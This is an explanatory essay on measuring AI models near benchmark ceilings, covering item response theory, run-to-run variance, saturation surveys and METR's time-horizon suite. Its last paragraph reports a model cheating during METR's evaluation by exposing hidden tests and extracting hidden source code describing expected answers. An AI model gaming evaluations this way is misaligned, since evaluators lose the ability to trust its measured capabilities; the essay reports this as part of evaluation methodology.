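Between the first row and the third, the gap shrinks to about a thirtieth of its size, while the standard deviation of a single run shrinks only to a fifth. The difference in ability is the same in every row, so these changes are due to the ceiling itself.

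Models A and B, introduced at the start, have pass rates of 98% and 99%, which are 0.70 logits apart. If item response theory describes them correctly, then on harder scenarios where A passes half the time, B would pass 67% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 130 runs per model instead of 2,300.

High discrimination doesn't protect an item from this loss. When a model's ability is two units above the difficulty of an item with a discrimination of 1, the model passes 88% of the time and the information is 0.105. If the discrimination is 3, the model passes 99.8% of the time and the information is 0.022, even though this item is nine times as informative as the first for a model whose ability matches its difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same point about whole tests, whose information depends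 on the ability of the models that take them.

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. They simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training and found that the most informative items were very easy at the beginning and very difficult at the end. They also tracked a real model, OLMo2-7B, whose accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level over the last 30% of its training. When they instead chose 500 items to suit the model at each stage, its estimated ability continued to rise. Someone looking only at the accuracy would have concluded that the training had stopped helping.

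*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a version of the theory to the results of 12 models on 11 well-known benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. The slopes of the items' curves at the best model's ability were also generally low, so a real improvement in that model would barely have raised its score.

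Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, refitted that model to about 29,000 of the items and counted how many gave almost no information (less than 0.0001). The share was 44.4% for a model of median ability and 88.0% for the strongest. But these figures were calculated as if each item's estimated difficulty were exact, although the estimates rest on the results of only 12 models. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in the difficulties, the share for the strongest model fell to 6.5%. An evaluator therefore can't safely discard 88% of the items on this evidence. The items above the threshold aren't necessarily useful, though, because even a small chance that an item is harder than estimated can raise its average information above such a low threshold.

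The same paper reports that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were clearly separated in ability. This result is doubtful because the 12 models ranged from the small Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3, and a score on 29,000 independent items has a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points. The wide intervals probably come more from the approximation method than from any similarity between the models.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* also allows each item a maximum pass rate below 1. An automatic grader that rejects 5% of correct answers at random would create such a limit at 95%. As a model improves, further gains in ability still raise its score less and less, but the noise no longer shrinks toward zero, because the grader keeps rejecting correct answers. Separating a model that solves 99% of the items from one that is 0.5 logits better takes about 8,200 runs of each model with a perfect grader and about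 62,000 with the faulty one.

### Near the ceiling, enough runs do work

These numbers are all finite. A score near the maximum loses some information, but as long as the success probabilities are below 1 and differ on average, an evaluator who can afford enough runs of the fixed set can still find out which model is better. If each model's failure rate is the same on every scenario, 23 or 24 runs of each of the 100 scenarios will usually be enough to separate models A and B.

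In item response theory, being at the ceiling differs from being near it only in degree, because the probability of a correct answer never quite reaches 1. A model whose ability is 10 logits above an item's difficulty fails it about once in 22,000 attempts. An evaluator would need about 1.8 million runs of each model to distinguish it from one 0.5 logits better, so on a realistic budget both are effectively at the ceiling.

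*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide good evidence for the objection. The study includes responses from 77 models to 1,000 adversarial prompts that people wrote for Anthropic. Of these models, 67 behaved safely on more than 95% of the prompts, so their scores looked almost the same, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart in estimated ability.

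Those two models do differ, but the ordinary scores show this without item response theory. One model failed about 43 times and the other once, a gap of more than six standard errors. The ability scale stretches the top of the range, which makes such differences easier to notice, but it stretches chance differences by the same amount. If all 1,000 prompts were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, the standard error of an ability estimate would be 0.16 units for the model with 43 failures and 1.0 for the model with one. A model with two failures would appear about 0.7 units less safe than a model with one, because of a single extra failure.

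If a model has no failures, its estimated ability has no upper limit, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. Spagliardi and colleagues, like Hofmann and colleagues, use a prior distribution of abilities, which keeps the estimate finite, but two models with perfect records still get the same estimate.

Cost is the most obvious limit on the brute-force approach. To separate a model that scores 99.8% from one that scores 99.9% on 100 scenarios, each model has to run every scenario 235 times, for a total of 47,000 runs. Small systematic errors also matter at that scale. If an automatic grader wrongly rejects 0.1% of one model's correct answers because of their formatting, it creates a gap as large as the one the evaluator is looking for, and more runs would make that gap statistically significant too.

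Whether such a difference matters depends on how people use the model. A person who gives it one task a week would see a failure about once every ten years at 99.8% and once every twenty at 99.9%. A company that handles a million requests a day would have 1,000 fewer failures every day with the better model. For many purposes, it is reasonable to conclude from two scores above 99% that both models can do the job. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a valid benchmark can saturate simply because the task is solved.

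A significant result on the fixed set is also weak evidence about other scenarios. The calculation that converted 98% and 99% to 50% and 67% on harder work assumed that a single ability determines performance on both easy and hard scenarios. But a model may fail 2% of easy scenarios because it occasionally misreads an instruction, and fail hard ones because it can't do the reasoning. Another model that misreads instructions less often would score higher near the ceiling but might still score lower on the hard scenarios. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own field, where a model may reliably refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material it reads. They also caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination are specific to the group of models used to estimate them.

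### Ten scenarios that carry the comparison

Real benchmarks usually mix scenarios that are at the ceiling with scenarios that aren't. Suppose two models, C and D, always pass the same 90 of 100 scenarios. On each of the other ten, C passes 50% of the time and D passes 60%. Their overall scores are 95% and 96%.

An evaluator who sees only those two scores and puts them into the sample-size formula will plan about 6,700 runs per model, or 68 of each scenario. This is too many, because the formula assumes that all scenarios contribute noise, and the 90 easy ones contribute none. About 39 runs of each scenario, or 3,900 per model, are enough. Of these, 3,510 are runs of the easy scenarios, which add nothing to the difference between the scores because both models always pass them. Running only the other ten scenarios 39 times each would give the same evidence with 390 runs per model.

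However, nobody knows in advance which ten to run. If each model ran every scenario once, both would pass about three of the ten by chance, and those three would look like the easy 90.

Splits of this kind seem to be common. Spagliardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 10% of the items in capability benchmarks determined most of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues found all-or-nothing results on most of their programming problems, which suggest the same, but these results describe one model at a time and include problems it always failed. A problem that one model always passes and another always fails is very useful for comparing them.

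With one run per item, the noise in a paired comparison depends on how often the two models disagree. For two equally good models, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the standard deviation of this noise as the square root of the share of items on which they disagree, however hard the benchmark is. Fewer disagreements therefore mean less noise, but they also limit how far apart the scores can be. If two models disagree on 3% of items, their scores can't differ by more than three percentage points.

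*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of routing decisions, shows how tight this limit can be. Pairs of its five best systems disagree on average on 3.6% of its 322 items, or about 12 items. At the paper's strict 1% significance level, the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect between these systems is also 3.6 points, so practically all of the 12 disagreements would have to favour the same system. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

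The ten contested scenarios also determine whether the result for C and D applies beyond the benchmark. D's advantage was the same on all ten, which is unusual. If D instead passed six of them 80% of the time and the other four 30% of the time, while C still passed each one half the time, the overall scores would still be 95% for C and 96% for D. Running each scenario 39 times would still be enough to show that D is better on this set.

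For the wider population of scenarios, D's lead is now much less certain. Even if the evaluator knew every success probability exactly, the choice of scenarios alone would give the one-point lead a standard error of 0.83 points. The lead would then be 1.2 standard errors from zero, and more replicates could not move it further. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 540 scenarios in the same mixture, even with unlimited runs of each. If the evaluator wrote only contested scenarios, about 47 would be enough, but the result would apply only to scenarios of that kind.

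## Repeated-run experiments

Several research groups have run the same scenarios many times to measure how much of the variance in real scores comes from differences between scenarios and how much from differences between runs. Repeated runs soon stop adding much precision to a single model's score, but their benefit for comparing two models ranges from modest to very large.

### One model's score

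In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues used the newest public problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each model wrote its solutions in Python, and LeetCode marked them as pass or fail using hidden tests. The median ICC was 0.744 for the 14 models with consistent settings, so about three quarters of the variance of a single run came from differences between problems.

The median repetition limit was 1.34, so even unlimited runs would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. The study's five runs gave about 11 of those 14 percentage points. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 2% for Qwen-Turbo, which had an ICC of 0.95, and by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had an ICC of 0.59.

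These medians were fairly stable. The median limit was 1.34 with a detailed prompt and 1.29 with a minimal one. The limits for individual models were much less certain. When the researchers recalculated Gemini 3 Flash's limit on random sets of 50 problems, the middle 90% of results ranged from 1.44 to 2.24.

Some of the variation between runs didn't come from the models. LeetCode rejected 7.3% of the programs for running too slowly, and a borderline program can pass on one submission and fail on the next. This makes the models look slightly less consistent than they are. But the researchers used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and warn that the limit could be higher at the temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies of repeated sampling.

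*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reanalysed a much longer experiment, in which another group sampled up to 10,000 answers to each problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and MATH, a set of harder competition questions.

| Problems | Model | Average score | ICC | Repetition limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
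| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama 3 70B | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 |

For estimating a model's average score on problems of this kind, 10,000 answers to each problem were therefore about as informative as two independent ones. The "hurts" in the paper's title refers to a different use of repetition, where a system samples many answers and returns the most common one. If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more samples make the system more likely to return it.

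Bay and Yearick also tested whether runs of the same scenario are independent, as the variance formula assumes. They used data from a small Llama model that had attempted 500 maths problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. If a session affected how well the model did on a problem, its success rates would have differed between sessions by more than chance would explain. The rates showed almost no such excess variation, and the estimated correlation was only 0.0007. This supports the assumption for one model at fixed settings. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of dependence among their five runs, although their checks could not have detected the provider returning the same stored answer all five times.

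### Agents vary more from run to run

Repeated runs average out more variation for agents, because agent runs can diverge early and end very differently. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The model's output was identical for 93 tokens. It then phrased its next step slightly differently in each run, which led it to search a single file in one and a whole directory in the other. After searching the single file, the model put its change in the wrong place and failed. After searching the directory, it solved the task.

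In this study, the researchers used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems graded by automated tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperatures. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the total score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5.

The paper gives no ICCs, but its averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough estimate. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks with the R2E-Gym scaffold, and its standard deviation was 1.5 points. Multiplying the square of 0.015 by 500 tasks gives a within-scenario variance w of 0.1125. The total variance of a single run is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. About half of the variance came from differences between runs, so the ICC was about 0.50.

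The same arithmetic for all 12 combinations gives ICCs from 0.07 to 0.82, with a median of 0.49. These are rough estimates, not results from the paper, and the individual values are very uncertain. With only ten runs, an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points is compatible with a true one from about 1.0 to 2.7, which would put DeepSWE-preview's ICC anywhere from 0.76 down to 0.

A second calculation gives some support to the middle of that range. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, which implies an ICC of about 0.6 if its success probabilities follow a beta distribution. For Devstral-2, a larger programming model, with the nano-agent scaffold, the two methods give nearly the same ICC, 0.74 and about 0.73. An ICC between 0.5 and 0.75 corresponds to a repetition limit of 1.3 to 2. Agents may therefore benefit somewhat more from repetition than the LeetCode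 models did, but repetition can still do little more than halve the variance.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times per question and calculated ICCs directly. They used all 165 validation questions from GAIA, which tests multi-step tasks that often require tools. They also used a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents. On FRAMES, the ICCs of eight models ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. On GAIA, the ICCs ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level, to 0.77, for GPT-5 with web search on the easiest.

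The ICC for GPT-5 on FRAMES was 0.50, so its 64 runs of each question were worth about two independent ones. Even at the lowest ICC in the study, 64 runs were worth only about 3.2. Some of the variation between runs may have come from the grader, because another model, o4-mini, graded the answers and the researchers didn't test its consistency. They also marked any attempt longer than 120 seconds wrong, so a slow search service could turn a pass into a failure.

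The paper treats a high ICC as a sign that an agent is consistent, and argues that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. GPT-5 therefore counts as both better and more consistent by the paper's rule, even though the published figures imply that its within-scenario variance was about twice GPT-4o's (0.094 against 0.043). GPT-4o was consistent in that it failed most questions on nearly every run, and its ICC was low mainly because its pass rate varied so little between questions.

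The ICC measures consistency when two agents have the same accuracy, because accuracy determines the total variance. If their accuracies differ, an evaluator should use w to judge how consistent each agent is.

### Counting every run as independent

Mustahsan and colleagues present two incompatible formulas for the uncertainty of a score. The first divides the variance by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. The second, later in the paper, is the usual (b + w/R)/N.

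The choice of formula makes a large difference for GPT-5's score of 77.3% on FRAMES. With 50 questions and 64 runs each, the first formula gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.5 points. The paper reports plus or minus 8.5 points, which matches the variation between questions. The published interval is therefore reasonable, but a reader who used the first formula would get one about a sixth as wide.

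Zhou and colleagues simulated the effect of this mistake on benchmarks like theirs. The 95% interval that pooled all the runs contained the true population score in only 60% to 72% of the simulated experiments. Resampling whole problems along with their runs raised this to about 95%.

Repeated grading by the same model also adds little independent information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. On a subset of 150 answers, about half of them correct, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

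Some statistical methods use the agreement between repeated ratings to estimate how often a judge is wrong, without any human labels. Under these methods, a judge that accepts the same wrong answer ten times looks reliable. When Zhang and Martinez applied one such standard method, it underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. A version that allowed for correlated ratings produced intervals that contained the correct value about 90% of the time on the balanced answers.

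If an automatic grader rejects a correct solution because of its formatting, an evaluator can't rely on running it ten times to catch the error. Repeated runs reveal only the cases where its verdict varies.

The number of runs needed to estimate an ICC is also in dispute. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC estimates fell as they added runs and levelled off only at about those numbers. But they calculate the between-scenario variance directly from the observed pass rates, without subtracting the chance variation w/R. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA level, that omission alone would give an ICC of about 0.64 with two runs and 0.58 with eight, close to the 0.65 and 0.59 that the paper reports. Most of the fall therefore appears to come from the missing correction, which evaluators can make with as few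 as two runs.

Zhou and colleagues made the correction and tested small pilots by estimating the ICC from two or three runs on half the problems and comparing it with the value on the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11, against 0.08 when they used all five runs on both halves. Most of the error came from the choice of problems, so extra runs of the same problems could hardly reduce it. Two or three runs are enough to show whether an ICC is closer to 0.5 or to 0.9, but not to measure it precisely.

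### Which of two models is better

Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and compared each with the one below it. They could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level, even though the comparisons were paired, which cancelled out shared difficulty. The top three models were statistically tied, and for every model but one, the plausible range of ranks covered two to four positions.

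That result concerns new problems of the same kind. For the 99 problems in the benchmark, a rough calculation from the published within-scenario variances implies that nine of the 15 neighbouring pairs differ significantly. Five runs were therefore enough to establish much of the order on those problems, but not on new ones.

The top models remain statistically tied even on the fixed set, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.7% and o4-mini at 86.1%. If that gap is real, each model would have to run each problem about 180 times to detect it with 80% power, and the result would still apply only to those 99 problems.

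Bjarnason and colleagues provide a table for planning such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. It uses the standard deviation of the total score between runs, σ, and the difference to be detected, Δ:

Runs per agent = 2 × 7.85 × (σ/Δ)²

Here a run means one pass through all 500 tasks. The table below gives the results for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Difference | Lowest σ (0.7 points) | Median σ (1.5 points) | Highest σ (1.8 points) |
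|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These figures are a reason to be cautious about leaderboards where each agent has run once. At the median standard deviation, the scores of two such agents must differ by about 4.2 points for the difference to be statistically significant, even on the same 500 tasks. The researchers point out that papers often claim improvements of two or three points. Larger effects are easy to see. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

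However, σ measures only the variation between runs, so the table applies only to those 500 tasks. Suppose two agents each solve about 35% of the tasks with an ICC of 0.5, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. Each agent's standard deviation between runs would then be 1.5 points, the median in the study. If one agent is a point better, 36 runs each would detect the difference on the fixed set 80% of the time, as in the table. For software tasks in general, the same 36 runs would detect it only about 26% of the time, and unlimited runs would raise that to only 32%.

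Wang reports much larger gains from repeated runs. In his comparison of two ways of training a coding model, which also used SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks contributed a standard error only about a sixth as large as the one from the runs. Averaging 36 predictions per task would reduce the total standard error to less than a quarter of its single-run value. Unlimited predictions could reduce the variance by a factor of about 37, compared with 1.34 for a typical model's LeetCode score.

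Expressing all the results as repetition limits makes them easier to compare. The figures for agents and for the LeetCode pairs are rough calculations from published numbers.

| What the evaluator estimates | Repetition limit |
|---|---|
| One model's score, LeetCode (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.05–1.71 |
| One model's score, GSM8K and MATH (Bay and Yearick) | 1.6–2.5 |
| One agent's score, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | about 2 |
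| One model's score, GAIA and FRAMES (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 1.3–3.3 |
| Difference between neighbouring models, LeetCode (Zhou and colleagues) | about 1.5–2.4 |
| Difference between typical models, MATH500 (Wang) | above 5 |
| Difference between two versions of one model, SWE-bench Verified (Wang) | about 37 |

The first four rows describe single scores, and the last three describe paired comparisons, where repetition helps more when the two models are similar. Almost exactly the same tasks are hard for two versions trained from the same checkpoint, so nearly all the remaining noise comes from the runs. Wang suggests that even models from different companies have difficulty with similar questions because they are trained on similar data by similar methods.

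The LeetCode pairs gained less because the temperature was low and many pairs were of models from different companies that consistently solved different problems. Five runs had already removed 80% of the variation between runs, and unlimited more runs would narrow the intervals for those pairs by only about 4% to 12%. Most of the 12 ties would therefore remain no matter how many runs were added.

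Wang found some exceptions to his pattern. One coding system used a fixed rule to choose among its candidate answers, which made its results unusually repeatable. Models that did little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU were also exceptions, because their errors no longer depended on how hard the questions were.

### How close these models came to the ceiling

None of these experiments compared two models that scored 98% and 99%. The highest score on LeetCode was 86.7%, the highest on GAIA or FRAMES was 77.3%, and the best agent on SWE-bench Verified averaged 63.8%. Wang covers many levels of accuracy, but he reports no separate results for pairs near the ceiling. His worked example of how repeated runs help uses models that score about 50%.

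The closest cases to a ceiling are individual models. Llama 3 70B scored 93% on GSM8K, and the Llama 3.1 70B that Zhang, Cai and Chen tested scored about 95%. In the study by Zhang and Martinez, three of the judges agreed with the human labels about 95% of the time under one prompt. But those three were less than one percentage point apart on 150 answers, or about one answer.

Over 10,000 attempts, Llama 3 70B solved nearly every GSM8K problem at least once, so almost none of the problems were guaranteed failures. But its most common answer was wrong on about 3% of them, so its failures weren't spread evenly across problems either. This looks more like set C, where a few scenarios are uncertain and the rest are safe, than like either of the two extremes.

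The evidence is mixed on whether the ICC rises or falls as models improve, so an evaluator can't reliably predict its value for a model scoring 99%. On LeetCode, the four highest-scoring models had some of the lowest ICCs, between 0.59 and 0.66, and on FRAMES, the top scorer had the lowest ICC. But GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o on every level of GAIA, and the stronger Llama model had the higher ICC on MATH. Wang also found that better models tend to have success probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which would raise the ICC.

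The ICC is also difficult to measure near the ceiling, because the estimate depends on the few scenarios that a model sometimes fails. For Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, the 95% interval for the ICC ran from 0.24 to 0.54, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Fifty runs are equivalent to 3.9 independent runs at the low end of that interval and 1.8 at the high end. Bay and Yearick caution that the estimate can even be negative when a model always solves most of the problems.

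For a rough estimate, suppose two models score about 93% on 100 problems, each model has an ICC of 0.41, and one is truly a percentage point better. Running each model 50 times on every problem would detect the difference on those 100 problems about 72% of the time. If the models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across problems, the same 10,000 runs would detect a one-point difference on similar problems in general only about 23% of the time.

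## Surveys and audits of saturated benchmarks

Most of the repeated-run experiments used benchmarks on which the models still had plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues collected published scores for 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how many no longer separate the leading models. They started from 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that AI developers published between 2022 and 2025, kept those used in at least five reports, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. By their measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation.

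Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the leading models can't be told apart statistically and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the models can't be told apart but their scores aren't close to the ceiling, the benchmark is only stagnant. In their conference slides, they give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, which is close to the maximum.

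### A worked value of the saturation index

The survey's index runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

R_norm = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Saturation index = exp(−R_norm²)

If the top five models have the same score, the index is 1. It falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and anything above that very high. Of the 29 saturated benchmarks, 14 were in the very high group.

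On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 99.2%, and the fifth-best was 98.2%. The survey gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for this gap of 1.0 point, so R_norm is 1.0/3.4, or about 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.087), or about 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate a standard error of 3.4 points for a 500-item test on which both models score almost 100%. The usual formula gives 0.7. Theirs is larger because they divide the variance by the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which treats 500 problems as if there were only 22. They explain that benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and that the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and hardly any measured saturation. But they assume the square root rather than estimating how much independent information the items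 contain. Miller's correction for shared passages made the 9,622 questions of the reading test DROP equivalent to roughly 1,000 independent ones, while the square root would make them equivalent to 98.

The next table shows the index recalculated with the full number of items for each of the survey's five worked examples. These are MATH-500; LiveBench, a regularly updated mixed test; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions.

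| Benchmark | Items | Gap in points | Published index | Index with all items | Gap in standard errors, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

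The recalculated index can indicate low saturation even when the top five models are equally good. Chance alone typically separates the highest and lowest of their scores by about 1.6 standard errors of a difference, which gives an index of about 0.07, in the survey's low-saturation range. The last column is easier to interpret because, if the scores of five equally good models vary independently, the gap between first and fifth exceeds 2.7 of these standard errors only 5% of the time. By this test, MATH-500 and LiveBench don't separate their top five models, LiveCodeBench only just does, and the other two clearly do. The models all answered the same questions, so the real noise is probably smaller and the separation somewhat better than this.

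Akhtar and colleagues also recalculated the index with the full number of items. The order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Counting more items can only lower the index, so at most 29 benchmarks could qualify with the full number. The survey is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks have more tightly bunched scores than others, but weak evidence that nearly half of all benchmarks have stopped working.

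The formula uses the best observed score in place of a ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition, whatever it scores. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues attribute to stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore include some that models have nearly completed and others on which the leading models merely have similar scores.

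One explanation for scores that level off early comes from Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces it. Arithmetic has a ceiling of 1, because the question fully determines the answer. Creative writing has a lower ceiling, because the best response depends partly on the reader's taste, and the prompt doesn't contain that. Majumdar divides what is missing into context that someone could supply, such as a relevant document, and subjective preferences that have no fixed value.

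He applied the saturation index to several kinds of benchmark. All but one of the writing tests were highly saturated, although most of the writing tests had top scores well below the maximum. The highly saturated maths tests all had near-perfect top scores. This fits his theory, but unreliable judges of writing, or models trained on similar data, could produce the same pattern. R* is a share of uncertainty, not a pass rate, so it doesn't predict the score where a writing benchmark should level off.

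### Age, size and the usual safeguards

Age and size had the most consistent associations with saturation in the survey. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Older benchmarks also have more citations, and citations no longer had a significant association with saturation once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age.

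Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this does not directly support adding scenarios, because the saturation index is calculated partly from the number of items. If one benchmark has 16 times as many items as another and the same top scores, its R_norm is twice as large. An index of 0.90 on the smaller test becomes 0.66 on the larger one, moving from "very high" to "moderate" with no change in model performance. Larger tests do have less sampling noise, but the survey data can't establish how much of the association goes beyond this built-in effect.

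Several common safeguards made no detectable difference to saturation. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. Tests that require a written answer were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests, and tests that avoid a fixed question template were no less saturated than those that use one. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49.

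The survey has too few benchmarks to rule out even large effects. Only four of the 60 were private. By the usual approximation, comparing their saturation rate with that of the 56 public benchmarks would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 70 percentage points. For the 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks, the difference would have to be at least about 36 points. Akhtar and colleagues say that their results reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but four private benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. Their advice against relying on privacy alone is better supported.

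Tests written by experts were less saturated than other tests of similar age. This makes having experts write the test the most promising design choice in the survey, although the groups still differed in age and the experts may also have chosen harder subjects.

### METR's suite ran out of hard tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed a test without a maximum score. Its software tasks take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, much as in item response theory, but uses the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50% success. It measures how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model can work on its own.

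When a model becomes too capable for an ordinary benchmark, its score stays near the maximum. On METR's suite, the estimated time horizon can keep rising, but its confidence interval widens because the suite has few tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change it to something like 8 or 20 hours.

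Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, exceeded the suite's range even further. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

More runs of those five tasks would help very little. METR already runs each task about eight times per model, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Suppose a model passes the five longest tasks half the time on average and the ICC is 0.5, about the middle of the estimates for coding agents. With one run of each task, the estimate of the model's pass rate on all tasks of that length has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Eight runs reduce this to 17 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 16. Using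 twenty such tasks with eight runs each would reduce it to 8 points.

Extra runs would still show whether a model passed a 20-hour task by luck and how often it could pass again. But if it passed all 228 tasks on every run, the fitted curve would never fall to 50%, and the results would set no upper limit on the model's time horizon.

Adding tasks did help in January 2026, when METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses, the upper half of the interval shrank to 56% of its former width, compared with the 67% that the square-root rule predicts for this increase in tasks. The rough agreement suggests that the number of long tasks was the main limit on precision, although METR also corrected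 or removed some tasks in the same update. However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

The human times are another source of error that extra model runs can't reduce. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If METR estimates that a task takes 16 hours when it takes 8, the task is in the wrong place on the curve for every model and every run.

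Difficulty for models also does not rise with task length as steadily as METR's curve assumes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and allowed the relationship between difficulty and the time humans take to curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but increased almost steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. No results show whether the relationship bends again for tasks longer than those in the suite.

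The largest uncertainty came from how to score cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed information about a task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR scored these attempts, the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. That is a factor of about 24, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often the model cheats, but evaluators would still have to decide whether to count a pass obtained by cheating.

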